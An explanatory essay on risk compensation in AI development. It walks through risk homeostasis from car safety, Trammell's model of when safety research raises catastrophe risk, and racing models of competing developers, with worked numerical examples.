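# Fixed risk tolerance at AI developers: does safety research lower risk or buy speed?

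## The argument and three ways a developer might decide

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do a good deal of this work themselves and also use research from universities, nonprofits and governments. Whether an advance in safety research lowers risk depends on how the developer responds. A company that learns to make its systems safer can keep its plans unchanged and run a lower risk, or it can build a more powerful system or release one sooner at the same risk as before.

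A developer has a fixed risk tolerance if it aims at one constant level of acceptable risk, whatever the state of safety research. For such a developer the argument goes like this:

1. The risk of a system depends on its capability and on the quality of the safety measures around it. Capability pushes risk up and safety pushes it down.
2. The developer wants more capability, for the revenue or for a lead over rivals, and only the risk holds it back.
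3. So it increases capability until the risk reaches the level it accepts, and stops there.
4. A safety advance lowers the risk of the system at which it stopped, which leaves the developer below the level it accepts.
5. It increases capability again, or brings a release forward, until the risk is back at that level.

Few people would dispute that capability and safety both affect risk. The doubtful claims are that risk is what holds the developer back, and that the level of risk it accepts stays the same when safety improves.

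Suppose that a system's chance of catastrophe, in percent, equals its capability divided by its safety. A system with capability 10 and safety 5 carries a risk of 2%. If researchers double safety to 10, the same system carries a risk of 1%. That fall of one percentage point is the safety gain, which is the drop in risk for a system of given capability before the developer changes its plans. The offset is the part of the gain that the developer's response cancels. If the developer moves to capability 15, the risk is 1.5% and the offset is partial, cancelling half the gain. At capability 20, the risk is 2% again and the offset is full. At capability 24, the offset is more than full, because the risk is 2.4%, higher than before the research.

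### From seat belts to AI

The general idea comes from car safety. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the first American car safety regulations, which from 1966 required seat belts and other devices in every vehicle. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls asking his research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant found no benefit. With other factors held constant, the regulations had led to more accidents but less harmful ones, and the same number of drivers died.

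The psychologist Gerald Wilde turned this kind of finding into a general theory. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, proposed that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the "target level of risk" in the population concerned. Homeostasis here means self-correction, which *Accident Models* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of health and safety, compares to the working of a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to take, and adjust their driving until the two match. On this account, a safer road changes the accident rate only temporarily, and a lasting change requires a change in the target level of risk. The article also gives the example of a cigarette half as deadly as the present kind. Smokers would respond by smoking twice as many, and some who would have quit would continue.

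Road evidence is much stronger for some offset than for a full one. The ILO Encyclopaedia, which takes Wilde's side, reports that German taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than taxis without them, and that their drivers drove more carelessly. It also reports that cars in New South Wales went 3.2 km/h faster for every 30 cm of extra lane width. The lane figure shows that drivers respond, but it does not measure how much of the safety gain the extra speed used up. Crandall and Graham (1984) returned to the American time series in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*. They found some offsetting behaviour but concluded that the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Peltzman himself now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and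 argue about the size of the response in particular cases.

Applying Wilde's theory to AI requires deciding which measure of risk stays constant. For Wilde it was accidents per hour on the road, or per head of population. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, accidents per kilometre fell a great deal over the twentieth century, while the rate per head showed no downward trend after allowing for periods of high unemployment. An AI developer could likewise hold constant its per-decision risk, which is the risk added by one release or training run, or its hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If per-decision risk stays constant, the hazard changes with the pace of decisions. A company that accepts a 2% risk per release and releases once a year imposes a hazard of about 2% a year. If safety research lets it release every six months at the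 same 2% risk, the hazard roughly doubles, although the company's tolerance per release has not changed.

Drivers and AI developers also get different feedback. Drivers hear about crashes and adjust, which in Wilde's account brings the accident rate back to target. AI developers have no series of past catastrophes to correct their estimates against, so they rely on tests and judgement. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a lasting gap between target risk and actual risk is possible only where people consistently misjudge the danger. Such misjudgement could easily be normal in AI, and a developer that sincerely aims for a 2% risk might run a 5% risk for years without finding out.

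### The dangerous valley, and crowding out

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is one of the clearer statements of the idea for AI. It examines ways in which work on alignment, the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended, could backfire. It calls one of these the "dangerous valley problem" and, in a note, classes it as risk compensation, the usual name for Peltzman-type behaviour. Stafford and colleagues had already discussed such behaviour for AI in 2022.

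The valley lies between two safe regions. If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer keeps it off the market, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very well aligned, the developer releases it and little goes wrong. Between these extremes, release is worth the risk for the developer, who collects most of the profit and bears only part of the possible harm, but not for everyone else.

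In this invented example, the developer releases any system with a risk of 2% or less, while society, if asked, would accept at most 0.5%. A system with capability 10 and safety 4 has a risk of 2.5%, so the developer doesn't release it and the public bears no risk from its release. If safety research raises safety to 5, the risk falls to 2% and the developer releases the system, which raises the public's risk from zero to 2%. Further safety advances lower that risk, but the system leaves the valley only when safety reaches 20 and the risk falls to 0.5%.

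This is a weaker claim than fixed risk tolerance. The developer in the valley needs only an upper limit on the risk it will accept that is looser than society's. It need not increase capability every time safety research leaves room under that limit. Guest and colleagues also assume that the developer has a reasonably accurate sense of the risk, and note that a developer without one might enter the valley unknowingly. They apply the problem to anyone who influences the decision, including regulators, and to training as well as release, since a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

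Guest and colleagues suggest remedies that change the level of risk developers accept, rather than the technology. These are licences that a regulator could refuse, and a clause under which developers would share out very large profits, so that they no longer gain so much more than they stand to lose. This approach fits Wilde's view that only a change in the accepted level of risk lasts. Guest and colleagues do not conclude that alignment work is a mistake. They list the valley third among four problems, in a rough order of expected harm that they do not defend in detail, and they expect that public bodies can mitigate all four well enough to make alignment work highly beneficial.

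They also raise a different way for safety work to come to nothing. Alignment research often makes systems more useful as well as less risky, so companies have their own reasons to do it, and outside funding for the useful kind might simply replace work that the companies would have done anyway. Economists call this crowding out. Suppose a company was going to raise safety from 5 to 10 at its own expense, and a foundation pays a university group to do it first. The company moves its researchers to something else and safety ends up at 10, exactly where it was heading. No offset has taken place, because the outside work produced no additional safety gain to offset. Guest and colleagues therefore advise public funders to prefer work with a high ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. (A technique that makes systems more useful or capable whatever the developer thinks about risk is a case of capability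 spillover, which is distinct from both crowding out and offset.)

### Three decision rules

Whether a developer offsets a safety gain depends on how it decides, and at least three simple rules are possible.

Under the fixed-risk rule, the developer picks an acceptable level of risk and builds up to it. Wilde's own account gives a reason to be careful with this rule, because his drivers target the level of risk at which the net benefit of driving is greatest. For an AI developer, that level may not stay the same when safety improves. It could fall, so that only part of the safety gain would be offset, or it could rise.

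Under the safety-budget rule, the developer gives up a set amount of usefulness for safety and accepts whatever risk results. The term comes from *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 post by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research. A developer that follows this rule can become safer in two ways. Researchers can improve safety technology so that each unit of lost usefulness yields more safety, or someone can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness. Giving up usefulness might mean running a slow monitoring system or, at the extreme, not releasing a model.

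Under the no-restraint rule, the developer builds the most capable system it can, as soon as it can, and adopts safety measures only when they don't require it to give up anything it cares about. Restraint is the difference between what a developer does and what it would do if risk were no concern, so a developer following this rule shows none.

Three developers, each following a different rule, can look identical before a safety advance. In the table, all three run a system with capability 10 and safety 5, at a risk of 2%, but they differ in what they could have built. A new technique then doubles safety to 10, and all three adopt it.

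| Rule | Could build | Builds before | Risk before | Builds after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk | 20 or more | 10 | 2% | 20 | 2% |
| Safety budget (gives up 2) | 12 | 10 | 2% | 10 | 1% |
| No restraint | 10 | 10 | 2% | 10 | 1% |

The fixed-risk developer uses the whole gain from the doubling to increase capability, so its risk stays the same. The developer with a budget still gives up its two units, which now reduce risk more than before. The developer with no restraint was already at its ceiling and can't speed up, so the whole gain lowers its risk. This is uncomfortable, because safety research lowers risk, as its funders hope, at the least cautious developer but not at the fixed-risk developer, which was holding back most.

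The fixed-risk developer gains time as well as capability. If ordinary safety progress would have taken 12 months to double safety, the advance lets the developer release the capability-20 system 12 months earlier. This assumes that the developer could build the stronger system immediately. If building it took another eight months, the advance would save only four, and the capability-10 system would carry a 1% risk in the meantime. So even a full offset can come after a delay, during which the public is safer.

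The three rules lead to different behavior that outsiders can observe. A developer with a fixed tolerance should sometimes hold back a system that it could release, then release it once its estimate of the risk falls far enough. A developer with a budget puts about the same effort into safety before every launch, such as a month of testing, whatever the tests find. A developer with no restraint releases systems on its engineering schedule, and a safety advance changes the date only if it also improves the product. Real companies may mix these rules or switch between them.

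The budget need not stay fixed. Redwood Research describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety advocate's beliefs but hurries because, for example, a competitor is a year behind and it thinks that letting the competitor catch up would be disastrous. Such a developer reweighs safety against usefulness as circumstances change. If each gain in capability matters less to it than the last, it will put more into safety as its lead grows. The budget is closest to fixed when the developer does not share the advocate's views and the two sides bargain. For example, employees who threaten to quit might win changes up to some total cost to the company. Since they choose which changes to ask for, they will pick those that reduce risk most within that limit.

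### When the pressure comes from outside

Redwood Research then adds a caveat to its own model. Much of what a company does for safety, it argues, may come from pressure by regulators, governments, the public or poorly informed staff, and satisfying those people may have little to do with lowering the risk. A company facing internal criticism will adopt the measures that calm its critics with the least effort. Outside assessors who have to justify their findings to an important audience will concentrate on what they can justify, and the company will work on the same things. Legislators who require specific countermeasures have to choose them in advance, partly by what an inspector can verify, and then resist lobbying.

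A fixed risk tolerance does not describe such a developer, and neither does a budget or a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A technique that would double safety may sit unused because nobody with leverage has asked for it. In the example above, capability then stays at 10, safety at 5 and risk at 2%, so there is no safety gain to offset. Redwood Research thinks such cases are plausibly more important than the simple bargain and need case-by-case judgement, including about what a company can be brought to accept politically.

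One form of outside pressure, a law capping the risk of AI takeover that each company may impose per year, would restore an orderly trade-off by in effect giving companies a fixed risk tolerance, whether they had one or not. Redwood Research doubts that such a law will come. It expects companies to impose takeover risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, and finds it implausible that the political fight would be over which of those two figures to allow. It thinks governments that believed such numbers would take much more drastic action through international coordination. So if a company showed a regulator that its risk was below a legal threshold, Redwood Research would doubt the assessment before it doubted the threshold. The same doubt applies to limits that companies set for themselves, because a developer can keep its estimated risk constant while its actual risk changes.

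## One developer without rivals: when better safety raises risk

An AI developer that chooses its level of risk as Wilde's drivers do could accept either more or less risk as safety improves. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell worked out when each happens in a simple case with one developer, one decision and no competitors. Other researchers had already modelled firms racing each other, but Trammell wanted to show what drives the effect without rivals.

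### The model

The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. S is the amount of safety work that people outside the company have already done. Once deployed, the system either causes an existential catastrophe immediately (human extinction, say) or turns out to be safe. Trammell calls the second outcome survival and gives it the probability

P = exp(−C/S)

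where exp(x) is the number 2.718 raised to the power x. Survival is certain at C = 0 and becomes less likely as capability grows. If C is half of S, P is 0.61, and if C equals S, P is 0.37. Only the ratio of C to S matters.

A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer and survival is worth C + k, so the developer's expected payoff is P(C + k). Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so one unit of C is whatever improvement adds one unit to the value of survival. This is only a choice of units, but his initial assumption that this value can grow without limit matters a great deal.

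The constant k is the developer's payoff if it deploys nothing risky and life goes on. A catastrophe has a payoff of zero, so k measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. It is zero if the two are equally bad and negative if life without AI is worse.

To find the developer's best choice, consider a small increase in capability. It raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S per unit. The developer keeps going as long as the first number is larger and stops when they are equal, which is where C + k = S. So it chooses

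C = S − k

and the chance of survival is exp(−(1 − k/S)). If k is positive and S is smaller than k, the developer deploys nothing.

### Three values of k, three results

If k = 0, the chance of survival is exp(−1), or 0.37, whatever S is. Every time safety doubles, the developer doubles capability, which fully offsets the safety gain. The developer maximises its expected payoff without choosing a target level of risk, but an outsider would conclude that it has a fixed risk tolerance of 63%.

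If k is positive, safety work backfires. With k = 1, Trammell's formulas give these figures:

| Safety work S | Capability chosen C | Chance of survival P | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.07 |

When S rises from 2 to 4, the developer would raise its chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if it stayed at capability 1, a safety gain of 17 percentage points. Instead it moves to capability 3, and its chance of survival falls to 0.47. That is 31 points lower than if it had stayed, so the offset is almost 180% of the safety gain.

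This happens because C + k must equal S. When S doubles from 2 to 4 and k stays at 1, C rises from 1 to 3, so capability triples while safety only doubles. At very low levels of safety, the developer has something to lose and almost nothing to gain from taking a risk. In Trammell's example, S is 0.01, and even a capability of 0.1 would leave a chance of survival of about 1 in 22,000. Better safety makes some risk worth taking, and the chance of survival then falls below 1.

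If k is negative, safety work raises the chance of survival. With k = −1, that chance is 0.14 at S = 1, 0.22 at S = 2, 0.29 at S = 4 and 0.33 at S = 10. This developer deploys even when safety is poor and survival is unlikely, because it considers going without the technology even worse. When S doubles from 2 to 4, the developer raises capability only from 3 to 5, which offsets only part of the safety gain.

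Trammell thinks a positive k is the typical case, which seems right for nearly everyone. The size of k also matters. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A developer who agreed with him would probably still put k above zero, but small compared with the prize. With k = 0.1, the chance of survival falls only from 0.41 at S = 1 to 0.37 at S = 10, so safety work barely changes the risk.

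The 63% comes from the assumed payoffs and the assumed shape of the risk, and it isn't a forecast of what any company would accept. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent from deploying artificial general intelligence could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should take larger risks than that. Like Trammell, it concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

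### Safety work as a price cut on capability

Trammell also explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. Suppose the government pays for a better way of growing carrots, so that the same land yields a fifth more. Carrots get cheaper, and the shopper probably buys at least as many as before. If she sees the two vegetables as much the same thing, she buys fewer potatoes. If she likes a stew with a certain ratio of carrot to potato, she spends part of what she saved on extra potatoes.

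In the model, carrots stand for capability and potatoes for the chance of survival. A developer that wants a 0.61 chance of survival can have capability 1 when S = 2, capability 2 when S = 4 and capability 5 when S = 10. At any given chance of survival, safety work reduces how much of that chance the developer gives up for extra capability. Trammell therefore describes it as carrot-farming technology, which a government should fund if it wants people to have more capability.

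The value of k determines how the developer responds when better safety lets it add capability at less risk. With k = 0, its payoff is P times C, so survival and capability are each worthless without the other. The developer then adds just enough capability to keep its chance of survival at 0.37. With a positive k, it also values survival for its own sake, so it can do quite well with a high chance of survival and little capability. This makes the two closer substitutes, and when capability becomes less risky, the developer gives up some of its chance of survival to gain more capability.

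### Aeroplanes, heroin and the ceiling on capability

No real technology offers unlimited benefits, and more capability costs more to build and run, so even a developer that faced no danger would stop somewhere. Suppose that it would stop at C = 3, again with k = 1. Up to S = 4, the chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.47, as before. At S = 4 the developer reaches its ceiling, and it can no longer offset safety gains with more capability. The chance of survival then climbs to 0.74 at S = 10 and 0.90 at S = 30. The relation between safety work and survival is U-shaped because early safety work brings the dangerous system into use and later safety work makes it less dangerous. Getting back to the 0.61 of S = 2 takes three times as much safety work, S = 6.

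Trammell illustrates this with aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly in them, and there would be fewer crashes than now. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, further work greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight. Passengers would gain very little from reckless flying (a slightly cheaper ticket, a few minutes saved on the safety video), so airlines had little reason to offset the improvement by taking more risks. The illustration switches measures, though, from the total number of crashes to the chance of a crash per flight. The total could keep rising while each flight became safer, if the number of flights grew enough.

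Heroin illustrates the opposite situation. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, yet far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so dangerous. It is also illegal, but Trammell thinks this too is largely because of the danger. People therefore get only a small fraction of the enjoyment they would get from a harmless version. Heroin now causes fewer deaths than alcohol. If it became as safe as alcohol, Trammell expects that more people would eventually use it than now drink, and that more would die from it than now die from alcohol. This thought experiment has no data behind it, but it illustrates that the further danger keeps people below the use they would otherwise choose, the more a safety improvement can increase use.

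The same idea would explain why studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, find an especially strong effect. Going slightly faster often makes a racing driver much more likely to win, so drivers would go much faster if crashes didn't hurt. Ordinary motorists gain less from speed, and airline pilots gain almost nothing.

In Trammell's model, the developer responds to safety improvements one-for-one until capability reaches its ceiling, and then not at all. Trammell is not satisfied with this abrupt change. Making planes 1% safer wouldn't make pilots 1% more careless, he writes, but it would surely make them a little more careless. The abrupt change comes from measuring capability by its value. Near the ceiling, large technical improvements add almost no value, so the last unit of value requires a huge increase in technical capability and probably a huge increase in risk. A sensible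 developer would stop slightly short of the ceiling, so further safety work could still lead it to increase capability a little.

### Other risk curves

Trammell shows that the price reading doesn't depend on the particular formula for survival. It holds for any formula in which a safety improvement lets the developer multiply its capability by some factor, the same at every starting level, and keep the same chance of survival. One commenter doubted the original formula because some useful applications of AI pose no existential threat. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the highest level of capability that is still perfectly safe, and that risk could start out almost flat above that level without changing the result. If P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, for instance, the developer chooses C = √(S/3), and the chance of survival is two thirds whatever S is. The risk is constant here too, but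 at 33% instead of 63%.

He also says that all his results hold for P = S/(C + S), which is slightly too strong. The price reading does hold, but survival now falls so slowly at high capability that more capability always raises the developer's expected payoff once S is larger than k. With k = 1 and a capability ceiling of 3, the developer deploys nothing until S reaches 1, then goes straight to the ceiling, and the chance of survival drops from 1 to 0.25. Further safety improvements raise it to 0.40 at S = 2 and 0.77 at S = 10. Safety work therefore raises risk only when it triggers the first deployment, as in the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe.

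In all these versions a catastrophe is equally bad however capable the system is. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) drops that assumption. Its example is a climber who asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher. If she is going to fall anyway, she will fall from a greater height with the chalk. The paper applies this to an AI system that keeps getting more powerful. If a failure does more damage the more powerful the system is, a safety measure that postpones the first failure until the system is more powerful makes things worse. The argument depends on the failure being certain. If the chalk might get the climber safely to the top, she may be better off with it, and the same goes for a safety measure that might prevent the failure altogether.

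### A developer that misjudges the risk

Suppose that the developer, instead of knowing the true risk, always believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, it picks capability 3 and believes its chance of survival is 0.47, when it is really 0.22. This developer is far more dangerous than a well-informed one, but more safety work still changes its chance of survival in the same direction, lowering it if k is positive and raising it if k is negative.

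An error about how much each advance helps is different, because it changes how much capability the developer adds in response. Suppose k = 0 and the developer believes that doubling safety work allows four times the capability at the same risk, when it really allows twice as much. If the developer starts at S = 1, where the chance of survival is 0.37, and safety work doubles, it quadruples capability and the chance falls to 0.14. If it underrates the advance instead, part of the safety gain remains. Either error is possible because nobody has measured how productive safety research is in units of hazard, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

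Trammell agreed with a commenter who suggested publicising how little a safety project has achieved whenever people believe it has achieved much more. By the same logic, the ideal safety advance would be one the developer doesn't know about, but Trammell notes that in practice a developer can only use techniques it knows about.

### The lag before the response

The order in which people act also matters. If the developer fixes its capability before others do the safety work, it can't respond, and the whole safety gain goes into lower risk. Trammell observes that people often reason as if this were the order. In his model, the developer sees the safety work before choosing its capability, which leaves the most room for an offset. He also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, which rules out crowding out. In reality people act in turns and respond with a delay, and risk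 is lower until they respond.

The delay also makes an offset hard to see, so a researcher who notices no acceleration in the month after publishing a paper has learned very little. Trammell makes a similar point about studies outside AI that found little or no risk compensation. Drivers take time to notice that their cars have become safer, and longer to change their habits. He also finds a complete absence of risk compensation impossible to believe, since people would obviously drive more carefully if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

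He thinks offsets are probably only partial in most cases, a milder judgement than his equations imply. He expects an offset of more than 100% where life without the technology is better than the catastrophe and current use is far below what people would choose if it were harmless. He notes that measured safety efforts usually do some good, and he attributes this to the lag and to cases where one of those two conditions fails, more often the second.

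### Who gains when risk does not fall

In the table above, the chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.41 while the developer's expected payoff rises from 1 to 4.07. The developer could have kept its old capability and the lower risk, so it must prefer the riskier outcome it chose. If everyone valued the outcomes as the developer does, safety work would be good for everyone even where it made catastrophe more likely.

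Much therefore depends on how the gains are shared. Suppose the public also values life without AI at 1 but receives only a tenth of the value of capability. Its expected payoff is 1 when the developer deploys nothing, 0.67 at S = 2, 0.61 at S = 4 and 0.77 at S = 10, so it would be better off without this safety work. If it receives half the value of capability, its payoff is 0.91 at S = 2, but 1.18 at S = 4 and 2.24 at S = 10.

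*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models part of this division for more ordinary harms. Companies that build products on a provider's language model bear safety-related costs. A safer model lowers those costs, which lets the provider charge higher access fees, so both sides have a reason to pay for safety. People who would be affected only by a catastrophe have no such contract and get nothing from the fees.

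One reader of Trammell's post doubted that developers and safety researchers want such different things. The reader argued that even people who care most about the far future should accept some risk from AI, because AI can help with other existential risks, and that the real disagreement is about how large the risk is. Trammell accepted that this may be the bigger reason, but he expected preferences to differ as well, because people who care mainly about the next few decades are more likely to work on capabilities. Disagreement about the overall size of the risk does not change his results, which change only if the two sides disagree about how much additional safety work helps.

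### Which safety work to choose

Trammell's advice assumes that the only aim is to maximise the chance of survival. Other things being equal, he would choose areas where developers need a long time to respond, and work that developers underrate. He would also choose work that greatly improves the safety of a system the developer was going to deploy anyway, but not of a stronger system it was holding back.

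In the model, this last choice can matter a lot. With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer deploys a system of capability 1 and the chance of survival is 0.61. If a technique removed all risk from systems up to capability 1 and did nothing for stronger ones, survival would become certain, because the developer would stay at capability 1, where its expected payoff is higher than with any stronger system. If researchers instead raised S from 2 to 4, which makes systems of every capability safer, the developer would move to capability 3 and the chance of survival would fall to 0.47. Trammell adds that there are many other reasons to work on the strongest systems. For example, if most researchers already work on systems that are close to release, work on later ones is less likely to duplicate what someone else would have done.

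The value of k also affects the choice. Trammell tentatively suggests that life without AI may be worth more in the United States than in China, because the United States is richer. If the two countries were building very different kinds of system, work that makes capability cheaper would then cause a larger offset for the American kind. The reverse would be true if the relevant Chinese decision-makers were more content with life without AI.

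He also points to measures other than safety work, such as informing developers who underestimate the danger, or a policy that both raises safety and limits capability. With k = 1 and S = 10, an unregulated developer chooses capability 9 and has a 0.41 chance of survival. A law limiting it to capability 1 would raise that chance to 0.90 but cut the developer's expected payoff from 4.07 to 1.81, giving it a strong reason to lobby against the limit.

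### The objection from lack of restraint

The main objection in the comments was to the condition that developers are far below their ceiling, which the commenter called "meaningful restraint" and did not think was happening. It might never happen if the world goes at full speed until it reaches either disaster or success. Developers would then be following the no-restraint rule, and safety work would simply reduce risk.

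The model supports this reasoning. With a ceiling of 3 and k = 1, restraint disappears at S = 4, and every later safety advance lowers risk by its full amount. The objection is therefore about whether Trammell's logic applies to AI companies, not about the logic itself. He largely conceded the point. He edited his introduction to say that he didn't know whether risk compensation in AI is large or small, and he agreed that developers were not showing much restraint. He was writing in 2024, when he considered even the most advanced systems "neither very capable nor very dangerous".

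But he thought there was a good chance that this would change. If developers came within reach of systems that promised utopia but carried large risks, they would have much more to gain from going further and much more reason to hold back. In the model, this raises the ceiling. With S = 10 and a ceiling of 3, the developer goes all the way to the ceiling, and the chance of survival is 0.74. If the ceiling rises to 30 while S stays at 10, the developer stops at capability 9, and the chance of survival falls to 0.41. Further safety work would then keep lowering the chance of survival until S reached 31.

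The commenter also considered such a future realistic, but argued that if many developers are holding back, the one most likely to press ahead is the one that most underestimates the risk. A shared understanding of the danger would make that less likely, and the commenter thought that much technical safety work, not only the testing of models, helps to build that understanding. Such work could therefore be valuable even where the offset would otherwise exceed 100%. Trammell replied that if so, risk compensation was an argument for making sure that safety work continues to build this understanding.

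## How rivalry sets the risk a developer accepts

The developer in Trammell's model decides alone, so the risk it accepts depends on its own values and on the state of safety work. A company with competitors also has to consider what happens if it holds back and they don't. In most models of races between developers, the risk a developer accepts depends on its position relative to its rivals.

### A lead pays for precautions

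*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind, which many later authors take as their starting point. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that goes from no precautions to full ones therefore needs one more unit of capability to keep the same score.

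A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If a rival's project succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by a distance D. If the leader chooses safety s, the next team has two options:

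- It can let the leader win. Its expected payoff is then s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It then wins, with an expected payoff of just under s − D.

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to D/e without losing the race. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's safety is D/e or 1, whichever is smaller, and the risk of disaster is 1 minus the leader's safety.

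When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a risk of 70%, a lead of 0.6 gives 40%, and a lead of 1 removes the risk. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so at e = 0.5 a lead of 0.3 gives a risk of 40%.

The risk the leader accepts depends on the size of its lead, even though its values stay the same. It accepts a 70% risk with a rival close behind and a 40% risk once its lead has doubled. Redwood Research's hurried developer likewise puts more into safety as its lead grows. An outsider who watched the leader only while its lead stayed constant could easily and mistakenly conclude that its risk tolerance was fixed.

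### Knowing where the rivals are

If the risk depends on the lead, it matters whether the teams can see the lead. Armstrong and colleagues compared three races, one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, one in which each team knows only its own, and one in which everyone knows every team's. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give average disaster risks of 0%, 33% and 42% respectively. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

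In this model, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because each then has to choose its precautions for an average race. A team that knows it is weak will take more risk, and so will two teams that know they are nearly level. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the conditions. Knowing everyone's can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with precautions.

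The model assumes that the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for two competing states. In their model a better score only makes victory more likely, and they call a race more decisive when a small advantage counts for more. They found that when states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous only when the race is very decisive. In a less decisive race, where a lead of a few weeks has little effect on who wins, it tends to make the race safer.

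Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled races in which the loser's system can cause a disaster. The more the overall risk depends on the loser, the more dangerous the race becomes. This is because the loser is usually the weaker side, which took fewer precautions, and because each side can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

A developer with a fixed risk tolerance would aim for the same risk whatever it learned about its rivals, even if it found that a competitor was two months closer than it had thought.

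### When one more step isn't worth it

Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, whereas the two firms in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) decide at every moment whether to keep developing. Both firms advance at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves.

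If a firm's rival stands still, one more small step by the firm raises all its future profits by some proportion, but puts them all at risk for as long as the step takes. A step that raises profits by 5% is worth taking if it carries a 3% chance of losing everything, but not if the chance is 6%. The firm should therefore continue until the proportional gain from another step falls to the chance of losing everything. Its patience doesn't matter, because each step increases and endangers the same future profits.

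Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to derive two limits on how far the technology goes when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to stay where it is. Beyond the upper limit, a firm that saw its rival stop would stop at once too. Each firm therefore knows it can end the race by stopping, so neither has a reason to go further.

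One of their examples shows how much of the accepted hazard comes from rivalry. Two firms share a prize, and each takes a larger share if it gets ahead. Per unit of progress, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 and the hazard, which starts at 0.2, grows at a rate of 0.4. The last column of the table gives the cumulative risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe before the firms stop, calculated from their formulas.

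| Case | Progress at the stop | Hazard at the stop | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms always split the prize equally | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Firms compete for shares, lower limit | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Firms compete for shares, upper limit | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

At the upper limit, 0.3 of the hazard a firm accepts comes from the growth of the prize and 0.5 from the chance to take market share from its rival. With these numbers, it is an equilibrium for both firms to go to the upper limit, because neither would gain by changing its plan alone.

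The firms in this example have a fixed risk tolerance despite their rivalry. They stop at a hazard of 0.8 whatever the starting hazard, provided it is below 0.8, so a safety advance that lowered the hazard at every stage would lead them to go further before stopping at the same hazard. But their tolerance depends on how fiercely they compete for market share, and weaker competition would lower it. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each further step adds proportionally less profit than the one before, and firms that go further stop at a lower hazard.

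### Rivals who can't see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh open with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the model, two firms at a high hazard are in this position, since each would like to stop if the other does but neither wants to stop alone. The remarks are weak evidence about the two companies, because a company gives up nothing by favouring a pause that nobody expects to happen.

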